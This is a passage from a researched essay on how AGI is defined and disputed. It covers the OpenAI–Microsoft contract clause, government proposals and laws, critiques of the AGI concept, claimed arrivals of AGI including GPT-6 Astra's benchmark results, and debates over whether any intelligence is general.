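OpenAI's board was to decide when a system met the definition, and Microsoft's terms would "only apply to pre-AGI technology", as Associated Press' *OpenAI reaches new agreement with Microsoft to change its corporate structure* explains. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by applying a definition with the gaps described above.

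A 2023 agreement added a financial test, which press reports call "sufficient AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's report that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the work-based definition still applied alongside this test.

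The figure makes sense as protection for an investor. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial, and the test would have let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could pay investors what they were due. It is a poor measure of intelligence, because profit depends on competition. A system that might earn $100 billion without rivals might earn very little with five equally good competitors. The test also concerned the ability to generate profits, not profits already made, so OpenAI could have met it while losing money. This weakens The Decoder's inference from OpenAI's losses that the threshold could be many years away. Somebody would have had to estimate the potential profits, and the two companies had opposite interests in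 the result. By mid-2025 they were in bitter negotiations, partly because they could not agree on what AGI meant, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*.

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. The new terms also made the panel's decision less important, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, and Microsoft could pursue AGI on its own. A decision confirming AGI would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to confidential research methods if that had not already expired in 2030. The announcement did not name the panel's members or publish the definition they would use. A neutral panel would have removed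 the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide whether work such as roofing counts. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They later amended the contract. Under the terms published on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

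Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies had dropped both the clause and the panel. Willison also concluded that the clause was gone, but added "as far as I can tell". The announcement does not mention AGI, so both inferred the clause's removal from the wording on payments. The inference is sound for the payments and for the exclusive licence, which no longer exists. It is weaker for Microsoft's access to research methods. Under the 2025 terms, that access would end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April summary does not mention that access. Even if that provision survives, far less money depends on the definition than before.

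No court has had to apply the definition. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk asked for a ruling on whether GPT-4 might already qualify as AGI. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that such a ruling could have affected the Microsoft partnership. Musk later withdrew that suit and brought another in federal court. According to The Information, the judge at the 2026 trial told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

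### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Two companies can renegotiate a definition of AGI more easily than a government can change one it has written into a law or spending programme. In its November 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before China did. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies the project would need.

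The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". These are very different thresholds. A system that equalled the median adult at all mental work would arguably meet the first, but it would be far from outperforming the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. On Google DeepMind's grid, the two thresholds correspond roughly to Competent and Superhuman. Congress could have paid for the programme, received the weaker system and been unable to tell from the definition whether the work was finished, whereas the wartime project could be judged by whether a bomb exploded.

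In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected to the idea for a different reason. They argued that rivals would respond to such a project by trying to sabotage it or by escalating. Gubrud had warned of similar arms-race pressures in the paper where he coined the term "artificial general intelligence".

Congress did not set up the programme. In November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Its purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI and federal data, not to acquire AGI.

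The main laws on advanced AI do not rely on the term "AGI". The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which perform a wide range of tasks competently but need not match people at them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Computation is a crude guide to what a model can do, but regulators can check it without defining intelligence.

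AGI has entered American legislation. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to study future AI, including systems that might approach or achieve AGI. No company gains or loses rights under this provision if a system qualifies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have more serious consequences for developers. It defines "artificial superintelligence" partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. Many researchers would call that AGI and reserve "superintelligence" for something far more capable. The bill adds other conditions, including long autonomous operation and the potential to escape human control, but a developer who relied on the usual meaning of "superintelligence" could easily misjudge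 which systems the bill covers.

### Whose purposes the term serves

Some critics think the vagueness is no accident, or that the goal itself comes from an ideology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the most developed case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of overlapping movements. Many of their members expect technology to transform humanity or are concerned above all with the far future. The argument runs roughly as follows:

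1. Engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for.
2. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly.
3. Its builders and funders pursue it anyway, largely because TESCREAL ideologies promise a utopia through it.
4. Those ideologies grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and keep many of its discriminatory attitudes, so the effort to build AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power.
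5. Researchers should therefore give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks.

There is evidence for the claim about motives. Goertzel, who popularised the term, has written a manifesto for cosmism, and Kurzweil is the best-known proponent of the singularity. Gubrud is a counterexample, since he coined the term in a warning about war. In reply, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) argues that the acronym lumps together people who disagree deeply. Some want AGI as soon as possible, while others think building it would kill everyone, so the label is a poor guide to what a person wants done.

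A more basic objection to the claim about eugenics is that a goal's origin does not show that the goal is incoherent or wrong. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and that history does not make correlation any less valid. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are also describing attitudes that persist and do harm now. That answer needs evidence about current systems and companies, and such evidence would count just as much if the history were different.

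The argument from testing is the most persuasive part of the paper, and it does not depend on the history. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it should carry, but "most economically valuable work" gives developers no comparable specification to test against. They can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, and restrict its use where it fails. The premise that nobody can test AGI properly is therefore too strong, although these tests only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

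Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term for a mixed set of technologies. They say that both promises and warnings about superhuman machines make the products look more powerful and distract from harm to workers and the public. They recommend asking exactly what a system automates and who benefits.

That is good advice for reading a sales pitch, and a financial interest did shape the definition of AGI in the Microsoft contract, which used a profit test. The vagueness of the term let OpenAI raise money while holding AGI back from Microsoft, but it also contributed to a long dispute between the two companies. The marketing also isn't evidence that the machines are weak. Bender and Hanna describe language models as machines that extrude synthetic text, but an agent matched professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects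 in the Remote Labor Index, a result their description would not lead anyone to expect.

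## Claims that AGI has arrived, and whether they can be true or false

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft never led to a ruling on whether a system was AGI, but researchers and executives have claimed since 2023 that AGI, or something close to it, has arrived. Only some of them relied on a written definition.

### GPT-4 and the unicorn

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. It describes a broad mental capacity that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI.

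GPT-4 might have seen the questions in standard benchmarks during training, so the researchers mostly made up unusual requests. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also asked for code to draw a unicorn. The version they used had learned only from text, but its drawings were recognisable, though crude.

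Outsiders could not repeat the tests, because OpenAI never released that version of the model. They also could not check whether the requests were new to the model, because OpenAI did not disclose the training data. In an article on the paper, Columbia Engineering pointed to the lack of a concrete definition of AGI and quoted Noah Smith of the University of Washington, who thought it too easy to transfer a notion about humans to machines.

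The claim was modest. GPT-4 kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so it could not learn from experience as the 1994 definition requires, and the word "incomplete" allows for this. But that word also makes the claim hard to refute. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at 27% on their scale, which a supporter could describe as sparks and a critic as a long way from AGI.

### The argument from breadth

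Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, dropped the qualification in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argue that narrow AI does a fixed set of tasks that engineers trained it for, whereas the language models of 2023 could do tasks their designers had never thought of. A user could describe a new task, or give a few examples, and the model would attempt it, on almost any topic and in dozens of languages. Since they hold that this generality is what separates AGI from earlier AI, they conclude that AGI had arrived. They do not count invented citations and arithmetic mistakes against this claim, because they think a system with every flaw fixed would be a superintelligence. They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is still recognised as the first general-purpose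 electronic computer.

The models clearly were broad, but breadth alone is not enough, since a system could attempt everything and do it all badly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig therefore say that the models perform "competently", without specifying how well a model must perform to count as competent. They also concede that models which pass law and medical exams are not fully qualified lawyers or doctors. The ENIAC comparison is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. A computer is general-purpose if it could run any program given enough time and memory, but nobody has an equivalent mathematical criterion for a language model.

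Google DeepMind's *Position* paper, published soon afterwards, placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI", one level below "Competent". The two groups largely agreed on what the models could do, but disagreed on how well a general system must perform to be called AGI without a qualifier.

Others rejected the claim outright. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true. Goertzel, who had popularised the term, argued the same year that many of the models' weaknesses came from their basic design, and that improving them incrementally with realistic amounts of computing power would not produce human-level AGI. His argument was partly a forecast, and the models he examined are now three years old.

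The argument from breadth returned in 2026. Willison (2026) quoted the novelist Robin Sloan, who wrote that "generality has been achieved" and that nobody would ever know exactly when. In February, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a comment in *Nature*, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. We judge that other people are intelligent from their words and actions alone, and Chen's group argues that we should judge machines the same way. By that standard, they say, current models already exceed what we ask of any one person. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say we can still recognise that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not.

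The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table could give the right answer to anything typed into it, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers. When a person answers well, we know that an unaided human brain produced the answer, and that knowledge is part of our evidence that the person is intelligent. This objection is serious if the question is whether a machine has intelligence. It matters less for definitions of AGI based on work, such as Gubrud's, because a table that always had the right answer would replace workers as effectively as a mind would.

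Daniel Story, another commenter, found that the definition from Chen's group is itself anthropocentric, because it refers to the tasks that humans can do. The group dismisses the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias", and argues that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. But if controlling a body is one of the tasks in the definition, the alien could be brilliant and still not meet it. The word "almost" in the definition may answer this objection, but only if motor control is a small enough part of the whole. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and concludes that the bigger problem is the question itself.

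### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) noted that he left others to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened like that. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold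 for AGI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. Three days after the launch, he wrote on X that AGI had arrived and pointed to the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). According to TechSpot, it was his second such declaration of the year, after one in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. In 2024, Huang had tied his forecast to a definition, saying AGI might be five years away if it meant passing almost every exam designed for people, according to a Chinese commentary (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). He offered no definition in September 2026. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

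Nvidia profits from the belief that more chips lead to AGI, which is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence but doesn't make him wrong. The Chinese commentary makes the more useful point that people can test "Astra is AGI" once they have a definition, whereas hardly any result from a single model could contradict "We are in the AGI era", because it describes a period.

Because neither man had named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. In its report of 10 September, the society found no generally accepted test among them. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. For Turing's imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier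 GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The warning matters for any definition that requires a single system to have all the abilities, as the one in the Microsoft contract did.

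The result that attracted the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model's two scores come from two ways of connecting it to the games. In the standard setup, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, and its best score was 99.9%.

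In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. These results suggest that its lower scores in the standard setup were mostly due to losing what it had already worked out. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But people don't lose their train of thought between moves, so the score with reasoning preserved is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

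ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who finished, excluding those who gave up. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, so the result matters a good deal under Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. Yet ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 covers only small, predictable game worlds with fixed goals. The organisation called Astra a step change but maintained its earlier caution about the benchmark and said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

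Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition, and in several cases on evidence that nobody had yet gathered.

| Definition | Did Astra meet it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Competent at a very broad range of information tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, but so did the chatbots of 2023, on their view |
| At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind's Competent level) | Disputed, because there is no agreed list of tasks; Forrester thinks it just qualifies |
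| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Shown for one kind of game only |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown; it matched professionals on about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| Passes at least eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage) | Not shown |

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition based on the well-educated adult, but after Huang's post he used the ten tasks instead, several of which Forrester considers closer to tests of superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable as applied to Marcus, but Huang had not stated any criteria for AGI.

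Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Such a gap would be the right kind of evidence against a claim of AGI, since a system that lacks one ordinary ability fails any definition that requires all of them. However, Walsh's remark was a prediction, and even if it is correct, Astra could still meet definitions that require only "most" tasks.

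### How three chief executives use the word

Sam Altman's use of the term has changed repeatedly. In September 2023 he announced, perhaps in jest, that "AGI has been achieved internally", then withdrew the claim a few hours later, according to Marcus. By March 2025 he had said that AGI was "coming into view" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*). That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (reprinted in Newsio, 2025, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI*). He later suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by" (Windows Central).

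In 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks. It is hard to find one definition that fits all of these statements, and a forecast from Altman is of little use unless he defines the term.

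Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mostly avoids the term "AGI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used "powerful AI" instead because he thought "AGI" was imprecise and burdened with hype. He described a system that equals or exceeds top experts in most important fields, works alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. This standard is much higher than matching a typical adult and easier to check, although "most important fields" is open to some interpretation.

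Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still uses the term but sets a strict standard for it. In a January 2025 interview, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He asked whether a machine could invent a game as good as Go, rather than only find new moves in it as existing systems had, or arrive at general relativity from what Einstein knew. Very few people could do either, so his standard is the best that human minds have achieved, whereas most definitions refer to a typical or skilled adult.

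An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) listed such differences among industry leaders and journalists and concluded that there was no such thing as AGI. It argued that the term had become just shorthand for the idea that something very disruptive was about to happen. But these differences don't show that the concept itself is confused, since each person may mean something coherent by the term.

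### Is any intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argued in December 2025 that the phrase "general intelligence" describes nothing, because even human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, we are good at the problems that evolution prepared us for and poor at many others, such as chess, where cheap computers beat us. We think of ourselves as general, he said, only because we cannot imagine the problems that we cannot grasp.

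Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also said it was remarkable that people invented chess at all.

LeCun answered with a calculation that brains can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, they can form 2^1,000,000 patterns. A visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. LeCun allowed the brain 10^14 connections and 32 bits to describe each one, which gives at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. The exponent for the number of tasks has more than 300,000 digits,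 while the exponent for the number of brains has 16.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to apply. LeCun's argument refutes the idea of an intelligence that is good at everything, which Goertzel already doubted when he adopted the term. It does not affect a definition based on the range of tasks people can do. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to calling human-level intelligence "general".

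Hassabis's defence is also weak, because an old laptop can compute anything computable if it has enough time and memory, so this sort of universality cannot be what makes a mind general. People differ from laptops in how quickly they learn the things that matter to them, which brings the question back to efficiency and a list of tasks.

In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, observes that companies and governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will bring, while researchers still debate whether the term means anything coherent. She disputes the view, common in speculation about AGI, that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. She argues that researchers who study human and animal minds tend to see intelligence as a mixture of general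 and specialised abilities that suit a particular way of life.

Her argument weakens OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". If there is no single scale of intelligence, a system that is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at remembering last week is neither smarter nor less smart overall. The argument is a much smaller problem for definitions that list abilities and set a standard for each, because they don't need an overall measure. A system either meets every standard or it does not, though somebody still has to choose which abilities to list.

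In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the vague term "AGI" by comparing it to a destination that is clear from far away and disputed close up. Travellers a hundred miles from a city can agree on where it is and which road to take. At the outskirts they may disagree about whether they have arrived, but their disagreement doesn't mean there is no city. Similarly, "AGI" was clear enough in 2002 to distinguish Goertzel's goal from a chess program. If Irving is right, we should expect the disputes of 2026 as AI gets close to the range of human abilities, and they are poor evidence that the concept was always empty.

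The defence works if the different definitions would be met at about the same time, but they may seem close together only because they are all far off. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour 69 years apart. Even if the wording of the questions explains much of that gap, a system could plausibly match people at most work on a computer long before any machine can replace a roofer or a nurse. In the years between, "AGI has arrived" would be true on some definitions and false on others.
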